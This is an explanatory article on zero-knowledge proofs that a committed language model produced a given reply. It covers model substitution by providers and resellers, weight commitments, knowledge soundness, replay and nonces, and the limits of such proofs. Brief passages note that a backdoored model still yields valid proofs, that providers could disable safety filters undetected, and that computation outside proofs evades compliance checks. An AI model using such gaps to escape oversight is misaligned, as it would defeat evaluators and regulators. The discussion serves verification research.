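# Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced an output: what they prove and why they are slow

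## What a proof of inference is and the problem it answers

A proof of inference is data that comes with an AI model's reply and lets anyone check that a particular model produced that reply. Inference means running a trained model. Most people use the strongest language models over the internet, by sending prompts to a company, the provider, that runs the model on its own machines and sends back text. The text doesn't show whether the advertised model wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two ways it might not have: a routing service between customer and provider may pass the prompt to a cheaper model, or an attacker may tamper with the reply on its way to the customer. In both cases the customer can still receive a competent answer.

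Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and released it on 2 November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the builders tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly downloadable model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

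### Model substitution

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call it model substitution when a provider advertises one model and serves the customer another. The obvious motive is to save money, since a smaller model, or a quantized copy with its weights rounded to fewer bits, takes less memory and computing time. Providers may also switch models for less cynical reasons, such as when the servers for the advertised model are full.

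*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher outside the FlashProve team, lists subtler savings. The provider can skip layers of the model, drop the early part of a long conversation, cut the hidden reasoning short, or return a stored answer to a similar question. Song argues that none of these can be detected from the visible text when done at low rates.

It is hard to know how often any of this happens. For the large providers, there is mostly suspicion. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which presents a proof system for small language models, cites users who noticed GPT-4 getting worse and guessed that OpenAI had switched to a smaller model. The evidence about resellers is clearer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it, and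 found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. It tested 24 endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's replies with those of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues do not call this proof, because a fingerprint match is only probabilistic and an unstable service can also give bad answers. They chose the three services partly for their popularity, so 11 in 24 is not an estimate for the whole market, let alone for the official providers.

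Tests of the output often fail to show which model produced it. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four open models from their own 8-bit copies, with 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about as good as guessing. The same kind of classifier reaches about 98% when the texts come from different models, so it can detect cruder swaps. Asking the model its name also works badly. A hidden instruction to pose as Meta's Llama sharply reduced the accuracy of that check, and direct questions about parameter count or quantization got a correct answer less than 5% of the time.

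A provider who expects an audit can also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, or mix two models at random. If a fraction *p* of the traffic goes to the real model, the customer sees the distribution *p*·P(real) + (1 − *p*)·P(substitute), and as *p* approaches 1, a statistical test needs more and more samples to detect the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for this mixed case, tried on 16 models. The test compares a relay with a reference fingerprint of the claimed model and estimates the share of replies that come from a substitute. But even an exact estimate would not tell the customer which model wrote a particular reply. A clean result also covers only the period of the test, as Zhang and colleagues caution about the endpoints that passed theirs.

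An outside evaluator, such as an institute that tests models for dangerous abilities, cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers now get. Pogorelec describes this as the same problem in reverse. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out this use of verification because evaluation results may no longer hold for a modified version. The report adds that developers have their own motive for such checks, which would help them guard their models against insiders and tampering.

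The customer needs something the provider can produce only if the advertised weights lead to the reply. A signature on each reply, like those mail servers add to email, would show only that the provider vouches for it. Song objects to signed receipts on these grounds, since the provider is the party under suspicion.

### From prompt to reply

To run a language model, the provider's software first splits the prompt into tokens, each of which has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model consists of its weights (or parameters), which are billions of numbers set by training, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the tokens, mostly by multiplying large matrices, layer after layer. The recipe produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ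 is its logit and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token from these probabilities or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

Each of those runs is either a prefill pass or a decoding step. A prefill pass processes all the existing tokens, normally the whole prompt, at once. A decoding step generates one new token, which depends on the tokens before it. A 500-token prompt with a 200-token reply takes one prefill pass, which produces the first new token, and then 199 decoding steps.

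The distinction matters because a proof can wait until the reply exists. The provider then has all 700 tokens, and the logits at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. A single prefill-style pass over all the tokens therefore reproduces every logit from decoding, apart from small rounding differences. FlashProve uses this to prove requests in batches after the replies are complete (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

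### Fixing the weights without showing them

A commitment is a short value that fixes a long piece of data while keeping it secret. The simplest kind uses a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of, say, 256 bits. The provider hashes its weights *W* together with a random value *r* and publishes the result, *c* = H(*W*, *r*).

This commitment binds the provider because nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are far more possible weight files than 256-bit strings, but with a good hash function, finding one is infeasible for any real computer. Changing one weight out of 400 billion changes the hash, so once *c* is public, the provider cannot pass off other weights as the original ones.

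The commitment also hides the weights, because the hash looks random and there is no practical way to recover its input. Without the random value *r*, anyone who suspected that the provider was secretly serving some public model could hash that model's weights and compare the result with the commitment. Working systems need the same two properties, but they use commitments with more internal structure than a plain hash so that a proof can refer to single pieces of the weights.

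### The statement, the witness and what the proof must guarantee

Once the weights are fixed, the provider can prove a claim about them. The exact claim is called the statement, and the secret data that make it true are called the witness. Qu and colleagues write the simplest form of the statement as *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *f* is the model's computation, *x* the prompt, *y* the output and *w* the weights.

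By itself that equation is almost no use to a customer, because a provider free to choose *w* could construct weights that give *y* for any input. The commitment prevents this by fixing the weights. The statement becomes that the provider knows weights *W* and a random value *r* such that H(*W*, *r*) = *c* and *f*(*x*, *W*) = *y*. The verifier, which can be the customer's program or anyone else who checks, sees *c*, *x*, *y* and the proof. The provider keeps the witness, which contains *W*, *r* and the intermediate values of the computation.

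The word "knows" matters because a proof that suitable weights merely exist would establish almost nothing. Many possible weight files share the hash *c*, and almost certainly at least one of them also yields *y*, whatever *y* is. Cryptographers therefore ask for a stronger property, knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can produce an acceptable proof must actually have a witness. Song requires it too, since the claim there is that the provider holds a record of a correct computation, though not that any particular GPU carried it out.

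Completeness, the least demanding of the three standard properties, means that the verifier accepts when the statement is true and the provider follows the protocol. Under Song's target, an honest service may fail to produce a proof for at most about one response in a million.

Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, and the designer chooses what counts as negligible. Song's design tolerates errors below published thresholds. By default, the chance that a cheating provider ever gets a response with larger errors accepted during the whole life of the service is at most 2⁻⁴⁰ (roughly one in a trillion), even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts to game the check.

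Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers define this precisely using a simulator, a procedure that produces fake proofs nobody can tell from real ones without ever seeing the witness, which includes the model's weights. If a simulator exists, a real proof reveals nothing useful about the weights, because the verifier could have produced an equivalent one without them. A dishonest provider cannot use the simulator to cheat, because it works by fixing the check's random challenges in advance, which no real provider can do. Zero knowledge covers only the proof, so a rival can still learn about the model from its replies.

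FlashProve's proofs are zkSNARKs, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. Succinct means that the proof is far smaller than the witness and that checking it takes far less work than redoing the computation. An argument is a proof that is sound against cheats with realistic but not unlimited computing power. Non-interactive means that the proof is a single message. In an interactive protocol, the verifier sends random challenges and the prover (here, the provider) answers them. A standard method, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, removes this exchange by deriving the challenges from a hash of what the prover has already sent, so the prover cannot choose them to suit itself. Anyone can then download the proof and check it offline. Qu and colleagues point out that some earlier schemes for language models did not allow this.

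The term zkML refers to any use of zero-knowledge proofs in machine learning, but ZKML is also the name of a 2024 system. Song uses "full zkML" only for systems that prove the model's entire computation, such as FlashProve and zkGPT.

### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose a customer pays for a model whose provider offers proofs. Before any prompt arrives, the provider computes and publishes the weight commitment. Razzaq calls this FlashProve's offline phase, and one commitment works for a very large number of requests. The customer downloads and keeps the commitment.

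The customer then sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns a reply. The provider also runs a second program, the prover, on the prompt, the reply and the weights, and sends the customer the proof. The proof may arrive well after the reply because proving takes far more GPU time than inference. The customer's verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, then accepts or rejects it. The verifier needs no access to the weights and, in FlashProve's case, no GPU, as Constantin notes.

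A dishonest router between the user and the model provider might send the prompt to a cheaper model and present the answer as the advertised model's. Without the advertised weights, the router has no witness that fits the published commitment. It also cannot reuse a proof from another conversation, because the prompt and the reply are part of the statement. If the advertised weights are public, as Maverick's are, the router could answer with the cheaper model and try to prove the reply afterwards. But it would then have to run the advertised model anyway, which defeats the purpose of the substitution, and the attempt would fail wherever that model's computation does not support the reply. If an intruder changes a word of the reply in transit, the verifier checks a different *y*, and the old proof does not fit it.

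The evaluator can use the same exchange during testing, verifying the model's replies against *c* and recording *c*. Customers who later verify their own replies against *c* know that they are getting the weights the evaluator tested, though the provider may have given the model different instructions. Qu and colleagues imagine regulators going further by frequently querying a provider anonymously, then demanding proofs of the answers and penalizing the provider if it cannot supply them.

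A penalty of that kind would need care, because a rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance. Fraud can cause a rejection, but so can a damaged download or a bug in the prover, and the verifier's answer alone does not distinguish them. The customer learns only that the claim about this reply remains unproven.

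## What an accepted proof establishes

An acceptance, unlike a rejection, has one exact meaning. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the check as a function of five inputs:

Verify(*A*, *x*, *y*, Com(*W*), *π*) ∈ {accept, reject}

Apart from a negligible chance of error, the verifier accepts only if this statement is true:

There exist weights *W* that open Com(*W*), and *A*, run on *x* with *W*, gives *y*.

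*A* is the model's architecture, which is public and specifies the layers and matrix sizes but not the weights. The simpler formula of Qu and colleagues, *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), leaves the architecture implicit. *x* is the prompt and *y* is the reply, both as sequences of tokens. Com(*W*) is the commitment to the weights, and opening it means producing the weights and any random value used to create it. *π* is the proof.

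The provider supplies the output *y* and the proof *π*, and the verifier need not trust the provider on either, because the check tests both. But if the verifier accepts the architecture, the prompt or the commitment from the provider unchecked, a valid proof can be about a different model or prompt than the verifier intended.

### Where the verifier gets its inputs

In the deployments that Gong and colleagues consider, the verifier has the declared architecture built in. Otherwise, the provider could send an architecture with each proof, including one that ignores the weights and always outputs *y*, and the proof would pass.

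*A* has to include the lookup tables and rounding rules as well as the layout of the layers, because proof systems usually work in whole numbers and look up functions such as the exponential in precomputed tables. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for models with public weights and covers every constant outside the weights with a second published hash. It requires that this hash never come from the server, which could otherwise choose the tables.

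The same rule applies to the weight commitment. A provider that sends a new commitment with each reply can commit to whatever cheap model it has just run, and every proof will pass. In Sable, the verifier gets the commitment from a registry that publishes it when the model is released. For a model with public weights, nobody has to trust the registry, because Sable's commitment contains no random value and anyone can recompute it from the downloaded file. Sable's soundness argument also assumes that every committed weight is a whole number between −127 and 127, but outsiders cannot check this for closed weights. Solberg proposes an extra proof of that range, once per model release.

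The input *x* is the full sequence of token numbers the model reads, which can include more than the customer's prompt. Providers often put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's text. If a customer asks for a comparison of two phones and the provider silently adds an instruction to favour one of them, the reply still follows from the committed weights, but on a different *x*. Solberg therefore has the customer's program do its own tokenization and requires the provider to hand over the full sequence, including the system prompt. A proof fails the check if the beginning of its sequence is hidden.

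Many providers want to keep those instructions private, so Song has the provider commit to them together with the weights. The customer then knows that the provider used the committed instructions but cannot read them.

A provider could also cut a reply short and prove the shortened version, because whatever a model has written up to some point is a correct output up to that point. For example, "This drug is safe for most adults" could be the start of an honest reply that goes on to list the exceptions. Solberg prevents this by including a stopping rule in the statement being proved. The reply must either end with a stop token, which marks the end of a reply, or reach a maximum length. No earlier token may be a stop token. The maximum length is part of a decoding policy, along with the temperature and the list of stop tokens. This policy must come from somewhere other than the provider's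 message, or the provider could set the maximum to the length at which it wanted to cut the reply.

According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default checks only that a single token is the most likely one to follow a window of text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Anyone relying on a FlashProve proof for a whole answer needs to know which policy the verifier applied.

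The statement that is checked may also differ from the written one. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in the proof language Lean, and running code, and that the team does not promise that the three agree.

### Existence and knowledge

The claim "there exist weights" is almost always true if read literally, because there are far more possible weight files than commitments. The 4-bit copy of Maverick that FlashProve used has about 2^(1.6 trillion) possible weight files, while a 256-bit commitment has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. This is why Song calls plain soundness "vacuous" here and asks for knowledge soundness.

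Cryptographers define what it means for a company's computer to know a witness by using an extractor, a procedure that takes any program able to produce acceptable proofs and recovers the witness from it. If the extractor works on every such program, then any program that produces acceptable proofs must have the witness available to it in some form.

One kind of extractor rewinds the program. It lets the program commit to its data, records the program's answer to a random challenge, then returns to the point just after the commitment and tries another challenge. Enough answers about the same committed data determine the data. This can be impractically slow in Song's setting. Song estimates that the number of runs could be on the order of the number of attempts allowed to a cheating provider divided by the tolerated chance of success, which is 2¹⁰⁴ with the default values.

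Song's extractor instead reads a list of every hash computation the provider has made. This works because the commitment requires the provider to hash the complete intermediate values, so those values must appear in the list. Song puts an upper bound of 2⁻⁸⁶ on the chance that collisions and similar accidents defeat the extractor. An earlier version replaced the hash with an algebraic digest that took less computation. Song dropped it because so many values share each digest that a consistent record always exists, and because computing a digest leaves no hash call for the extractor to read.

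One weakness of the argument is that it treats the hash function as ideally random and assumes the provider computed every hash the proof checks internally. Song calls this a heuristic for the actual hash function, shared by every system that hashes inside the proof and extracts outside it.

The customer needs both the proof's knowledge property and the commitment's binding property to conclude that replies proved against the same Com(*W*) follow from the same weights. Suppose the provider proves one reply on Monday and another on Friday, both against Com(*W*). The extractor recovers weights *W*₁ from the Monday proof and *W*₂ from the Friday proof. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ differed, they would be two weight files with the same commitment, which the binding property makes infeasible to find.

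### Holding a trace and running the model

Even with knowledge soundness, an accepted proof is a claim about what the provider has, which customers may easily mistake for a claim about what the provider's machines did. Song's November 2026 proposal, FlashProve-Next, carefully distinguishes the two. It is meant for commercial services that run in ordinary floating point and keep their system prompts and reasoning hidden. After finishing a reply, the provider commits to the trace (the record of the computation's intermediate values) and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct. Because this checks only a sample, it supports a weaker claim than a full proof would. Song's largest complete demonstrations are still small. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU.

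Song describes the claim an accepted proof establishes as "about possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". A provider could produce such a trace on rented machines or days after sending the reply. Gong and colleagues describe services that answer first and prove a reply only when an auditor selects it. These services rebuild the witness by rerunning the same deterministic computation.

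The provider could even have a small model draft the reply and use the advertised model only to check the draft. Song counts this as legitimate if every final token satisfies the advertised model's sampling rule, since providers already speed up their services this way. Any token that fails the rule counts as a violation.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to make proving more efficient. Its proof covers every generated token of a reply, but it certifies that the finished sequence is correct without reproducing the generation process, which would take much more computation to encode.

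For a customer who wants the right model's answer, proof that the provider possesses a compliant trace is usually enough. Song argues that reconstructing such a trace later takes at least as much computation as honest inference, so a provider has no reason to answer dishonestly and reconstruct the trace afterwards. An investigator who needs to know which machine ran a model, and when, needs other evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes one source, the confidential-computing features of recent processors, which can attest that nobody has altered the code running on them. Song objects that this shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware.

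### Truth, safety and the model's name

A correct computation can produce a false answer. In the reseller study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash got about one in six medical questions wrong even through the official service, and a proof would have passed for those answers too. Similarly, if a model searches the web and repeats an error it finds there, the error is part of its input, and the proof covers only what the model did with it. Song lists the truth of tool outputs among the things FlashProve-Next does not protect. The list also includes a model that cuts its own reasoning short under the committed instructions. The resulting answer may be poor, but the committed model still produced it.

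Safety depends on how a model behaves over many prompts, but a proof covers only one. A model with a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour set off by a hidden trigger, produces valid proofs whether or not the trigger is present. Song places backdoors outside the scope of verifiable inference and cites research in which poisoned weights turned harmless rounding differences between systems into different outputs. An evaluator whose system rounds differently from the one serving customers could test the right weights and still miss the behaviour customers get. A shared commitment therefore connects an evaluation to a later reply only if both use the same arithmetic and instructions.

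The proven statement doesn't include the model's name. Gong and colleagues call the guarantee relative to the commitment because it ties the reply to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model. Anthropic made a similarly limited promise, which the AViD report quotes as a plan to make outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights".

A provider could commit to last year's version of its model, advertise this year's, and pass every check. A customer could use the public architecture to detect a substitute of a different size or shape, but not an older or more cheaply trained version with the same shape. FlashProve-Next also hides the architecture, so a customer could not detect either kind of substitute this way. The customer therefore needs a party it trusts to vouch that the commitment belongs to the advertised model, which makes the committed weights an attested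 weight set.

### Freshness and replay

A valid proof stays valid, so a provider could store a reply with its proof and send both again to the next customer who asks the same question. Most customers might not mind, but replays would mislead an evaluator who asks a model the same question 1,000 times to measure how often it gives a dangerous answer. If the model does so 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in 1,000 independent replies is about one in 23,000. A provider that replays one safe reply 1,000 times can guarantee that the evaluator sees none, with a valid proof for each reply.

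To prevent the provider from reusing an old proof, the customer sends a client nonce, a random number chosen for one request and never used again. The nonce goes into the public statement, and the customer's verifier rejects any proof whose nonce differs from the one it sent. Song requires at least 128 random bits, which makes an accidental repeat practically impossible. The nonce also gives the proof an earliest date, because the provider could not have made the proof before it knew the nonce.

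In Sable, Solberg also hashes the nonce together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding policy to get a seed that determines every random choice in the reply. Without this, a provider could generate replies until it got one it liked. If a model recommends the provider's own product in 5% of its replies, a provider that controlled the randomness would need about 20 attempts on average to get one that does. Because the customer's nonce fixes the seed, the provider gets only one attempt per request.

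The provider can still refuse to answer, blame an outage and wait for the customer to try again with a new nonce. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt, or release the nonce only after the provider has committed to answering.

At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so the seed has no effect. Solberg considers replay harmless in that case because a new computation would give the same reply.

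In FlashProve-Next, by contrast, the server adds its own nonce to each attempt, because a customer who could repeat the same randomness with different prompts might learn about the model's hidden scores. But this lets the provider draw new nonces until it likes the reply, and Song explicitly excludes that manipulation from the guarantee. Each new attempt requires a full generation, so the provider saves no money this way, but it may want to influence its users. Sable's rule is better for an evaluator who measures how often rare behaviour occurs.

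In a conversation, a provider could also reuse an earlier state or split the history into two versions. Song therefore gives every turn a short public value, computed from the previous turn's value, the new messages and the hidden history. Customers can detect the reuse of an earlier state only if they keep the latest value they verified.

### Other computation, and how much of it

Constantin mentions that regulators could use proofs to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast developers advance their models. Both uses require checking everything a data centre does, but each proof covers only one reply. A provider could prove that a million replies came from an approved model while training a forbidden one elsewhere.

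In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) discusses schemes meant to show that monitored chips run only permitted models. Lui describes zero-knowledge proofs as one possible technical check and says such schemes also need measures to account for undeclared computation. Counting valid proofs cannot reveal this computation, because computation run without a proof leaves no gap in the series of proofs.

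*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead relies by default on evidence from taps on the data centre's network, with checks on the chips' memory as an option. Inspectors would draw random samples from records the operator committed to in advance, and evaluate those samples on machines cut off from any network or, if the technology matures, with zero-knowledge proofs. The taps and memory checks address whether the records are complete, while a proof shows whether a recorded computation is what the operator declared.

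People also take a proof as evidence that computing work was done. Gong and colleagues quote the glossary of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, which describes such a certificate as "confirming that a certain computation has been done". In July 2026 they showed that a valid proof does not establish that the prover did as much computing as the model's declared size suggests. Their result applies to private weights that are not tied to a known reference model. A customer who pays by model size, or a regulator whose rules depend on it, therefore needs either a trusted party to inspect the weights or measurements of what the hardware did.

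The table applies when the proof covers the whole inference and the verifier got the architecture, the policy and the commitment from a source other than the provider's reply. A proof that covers only part of the inference establishes less, even where the table has "yes".

| Claim | Does a full proof establish it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The reply follows from the committed weights on this prompt | Yes | None, if the verifier program is correct and the cryptographic assumptions hold |
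| The provider had a valid trace when it made the proof | Yes, given knowledge soundness | None beyond the same conditions |
| Two replies came from the same weights | Yes, if both proofs use the same commitment | None beyond the same conditions |
| The reply is complete | Only if the statement includes a stopping rule | Otherwise, a separate check that the provider did not cut the reply short |
| The reply is fresh and not a replay | Only if the statement includes a client nonce | The customer's own record of the nonce; a count of refusals if the provider could be waiting for a better one |
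| A particular GPU ran the model at a particular time | No | Hardware attestation or records from network taps |
| The answer is true | No | An independent check of the facts, including any tool outputs |
| The model is safe | No | An evaluation of the same weights with the same instructions and arithmetic |
| The weights are those of a named model | No | A trusted party that vouches for the commitment, or public weights from which anyone can recompute it |
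| No other computation took place | No | A complete account of what the provider's hardware did |
| The provider spent a large amount of computation | No | Inspection of the weights by a trusted party, or measurements of hardware use |

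## Tying the commitment to a known model and a known policy

A weight commitment alone doesn't identify the model it belongs to. Someone has to link the commitment to, say, a safety institute's March test before a customer can conclude that a proven reply came from the model tested.

### Building the commitment

Hashing the whole weight file gives a commitment, but a proof then has to process the entire file to check a single number in it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The provider cuts the data into blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, the root. To show that a block belongs to the tree, the provider supplies the block and one neighbouring hash per level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. With a million blocks, that takes 20 hashes from the provider.

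The confidential-computing company Tinfoil (2026) uses a tree of this kind to protect model weights on disk. As the server reads each block, Tinfoil's Modelwrap system checks it against the root, much as Android phones have checked their system software since 2013. Weights suit this method because they are large and do not change while the model is running.

The verifier of a proof of inference checks only a few positions. If it checked a few hundred blocks of unencoded weights, it would probably miss a change to one weight in a billion. The provider therefore also encodes the weights before hashing them, using an error-correcting code that spreads each weight over many positions. In one standard form of the Reed–Solomon code, the weights in a row become the coefficients of a polynomial, and the encoded row lists the polynomial's values at many points.

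For example, a row with only two weights, 3 and 5, gives the polynomial 3 + 5*t*. Its values at *t* = 1 to 8 are 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33, 38 and 43. Changing either weight gives a different straight line. Two different lines meet at most once, so at least seven of the eight values change.

Song also uses four encoded values for every original one. At that ratio, two different encoded rows agree at fewer than a quarter of their positions, so ten random checks miss a difference less than once in a million times. Song stacks the encoded rows into a matrix, hashes each column together with a random number, and builds the tree from these hashes. The published identifier is a single hash of this tree's root, the root of a second tree for the weights exactly as deployed, and a value for the configuration.

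FlashProve's commitment is hash-based too. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that its security rests on the BLAKE2 hash function rather than elliptic curves, so in theory it resists quantum computers. The commitment is computed once per model, which takes about 39 minutes on a single H100 GPU for Maverick. According to Pogorelec, it then covers roughly 16 million requests, and each customer downloads 6.5 MB. A single root would be only 32 bytes, so the download must contain much more than that.

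### How proofs use up a commitment's secrecy

The limit on the number of requests probably exists because each proof reveals a few of the encoded values. In the example above, any two values are enough to find the line, and with it both weights. The provider can delay this by adding random coefficients. With one random number, say 4, the polynomial becomes 3 + 5*t* + 4*t*². Its first value, 12, tells an outsider nothing about the weights, because every possible pair of weights fits some choice of the random number. The second value, 29, lets the outsider cancel the random number and learn that three times the first weight plus twice the second is 19. A third value gives away everything. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime, which allows the random number to hide the weights completely.)

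Song proves that the same thing happens to any hash-based commitment whose proofs openly reveal values from the same encoded data. Outsiders can decode a row once they have seen as many of its values as it has weights and random numbers combined. Fresh randomness in each proof doesn't prevent this, because the verifier has to read the original values to compare them with the root.

At the 110 tokens per second that Pogorelec reports for one H100, a single GPU would take almost five years to reach the limit by proving 16 million requests of 1,024 tokens. A thousand GPUs running continuously would reach it in under two days. Once a provider reaches the limit, it needs a new commitment with fresh randomness.

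FlashProve-Next avoids the limit by never showing the encoded values to the verifier. Each proof still draws 123 random columns, and their positions are public. But the provider keeps the columns' contents and their paths through the hash tree in the witness, and proves that they lead to the published root. The verifier learns only that the check succeeded, so the leak does not grow with the number of proofs. The public positions don't reveal which layer the proof was about, because each row of the matrix holds one tile (a rectangular piece of a weight matrix), so every column contains one value from every tile in the model.

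This requires extra computation and storage from the provider. The prover must verify the tree's hashes inside the proof, which takes far more computation than hashing normally. The encoded weights take about 32 bytes per parameter, or 64 with the error bounds that Song commits alongside them. For a model of Maverick's size, that would be roughly 13 or 26 terabytes, compared with the 232 GB that 杨 gives for its quantized weights.

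The provider also has to publish a one-time setup proof that the encoded data are well formed and match the deployed weights, and that the provider has not rounded the weights more coarsely for the proof. For Qwen3-0.6B on a consumer GPU, Song needed about an hour to make this proof and a minute to check it. Song argues mathematically that the commitment can be reused indefinitely, but has not yet shown zero knowledge for the newest and fastest version of the prover.

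A provider can also choose a commitment that it re-randomizes for each proof. Pedersen commitments allow this, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for certifying trained models, uses them. A Pedersen commitment combines each row of weights with a random number to produce a single point on an elliptic curve. The provider can then prove facts about the row without revealing any of it. *zkLLMPoT* reports that committing takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on an A100 GPU, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours, compared with FlashProve's 39 minutes on a newer GPU. A large quantum computer could also break the binding property, letting a provider claim different weights for an old commitment, although the original weights would stay secret.

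### From a published commitment to an attested weight set

Everyone has to see the same commitment value. A provider that posted the value on its own website could replace it later, or show one value to an evaluator and another to customers. The evaluator and the customers would both see valid proofs, but the evaluator's results would be about a model that no customer gets.

Public append-only logs already solve this problem for the certificates that identify websites. The operator keeps all entries in a hash tree and regularly signs and publishes the root. Anyone who holds an older root can ask for a short proof that the new tree contains all the old entries in the same order. Independent monitors compare the roots they receive, so an operator who shows different versions to different people risks being caught. A log of model commitments could work the same way, with each entry giving the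 provider, the model's name and version, the commitment and the date.

A log entry still records only the provider's claim that the commitment belongs to the named model. If the provider commits to a cheaper model from the start, the log preserves the false entry. But the provider now has to make the same false claim to every customer, and an evaluator can test it.

The evaluator takes the commitment from the log before sending any test questions. Otherwise, a provider that knew the questions could train a special set of weights on them and commit to those. The evaluator then sends the questions with fresh nonces and counts a reply only if its proof passes against the logged commitment. The evaluator also needs proofs that cover whole replies, but FlashProve checks only a single token by default.

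At FlashProve's reported speed, one GPU could prove 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 26 hours, so proving a test made of short questions and answers is practical. Tests in which the model works as an agent can run to millions of tokens, and each million would take about two and a half hours to prove.

If the provider gives the evaluator the weights, the evaluator can check them against the commitment once, by recomputing it with the provider's random values, and then run its tests without proofs. Some tests require access to the weights anyway, such as those that retrain the model to see whether its safeguards can be removed. A provider worried about leaks may prefer to keep the weights and generate proofs instead.

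After the tests, the evaluator signs a statement containing the commitment and the results. The log can store this statement next to the provider's entry. The statement should also identify the verifier version and the instructions and sampling settings used in the tests, and include an expiry date, so that a customer's program can tell whether the results apply. The weights are now an attested weight set, which customers can rely on as long as the evaluator is honest and has kept its signing key safe.

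When the provider changes the weights, the model needs a new commitment. The evaluator's signature doesn't carry over, nor should it, because even a short round of extra training can change how a model behaves. Computing a new commitment takes less than an hour, so the slow part of an update is repeating the evaluation. Until then, the provider could log the new version as untested and keep serving the old one to customers who need the tested model.

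Proofs against an old version's commitment keep passing forever. So if the evaluator later finds a flaw in a version it approved, it has to log a withdrawal, and customers' programs have to check for withdrawals before accepting a proof. An update can also take effect mid-conversation. In FlashProve-Next the customer can see this, because the public value that links the turns includes the model's identifier.

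A provider may also need a new commitment even when the model hasn't changed. In FlashProve, the provider commits to the same weights again with fresh randomness after 16 million requests. Both commitments hide the weights, so outsiders can't tell that they are the same, and the evaluator's signature on the old commitment can't vouch for the new one. The provider would have to prove in zero knowledge that the two commitments contain the same weights. If the evaluator holds the weights, the provider could instead make several commitments in advance and ask the evaluator to recompute and sign them all.

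### Instructions, sampling and filters

The same weights can behave very differently under different settings, so a provider's policy depends partly on those settings. FlashProve-Next hashes the settings that change often separately and includes that hash in the published identifier. These settings include the hidden system prompt, the parameters of the sampling rule and a secret key that generates the randomness for sampling. The provider pads the prompt to a fixed length so that the size of the proof doesn't reveal the prompt's original length. Each proof recomputes the hash and shows that the model's input contains the committed prompt.

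When the provider edits its prompt, it recomputes only this small hash and reuses the large commitment to the weights. The current version of the system still repeats the setup proof, however. The edit changes the published identifier, so customers can see that the configuration changed, but not what changed.

An evaluator could read the prompt in confidence and describe it in the signed statement. But in Song's design the same hash covers the prompt and the secret sampling key, so the provider would have to show the evaluator both, or prove separately that the hash was computed from the prompt it showed.

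To check the sampling rule, the proof recomputes the model's logits at randomly chosen steps. It then tests whether the committed rule and key could have produced the token in the reply, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could break the rule for just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many checks. The first version also excludes sampling settings chosen by the customer, such as a temperature sent with the prompt.

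Output constraints get a stricter check, which tolerates no errors. Many services can make a reply follow a format the customer specifies, such as a form whose "approved" field must be true or false. FlashProve-Next translates the specification into a state machine with at most 128 states that determines which tokens may come next at each point, and the proof checks every token against it. If a specification includes an unsupported requirement, such as that all items in a list differ, the service refuses it under a public rule. A valid proof shows that the "approved" field contains true or false, but not that the decision was right.

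Filters are harder to cover because they are usually separate models. A provider may run one classifier on the prompt to block dangerous requests and another on the reply. The main model's proof is valid whether or not the filters run, so an auditor who sees only that proof cannot tell if the provider has disabled them. Song leaves filters out of the first version and suggests covering them with separate commitments.

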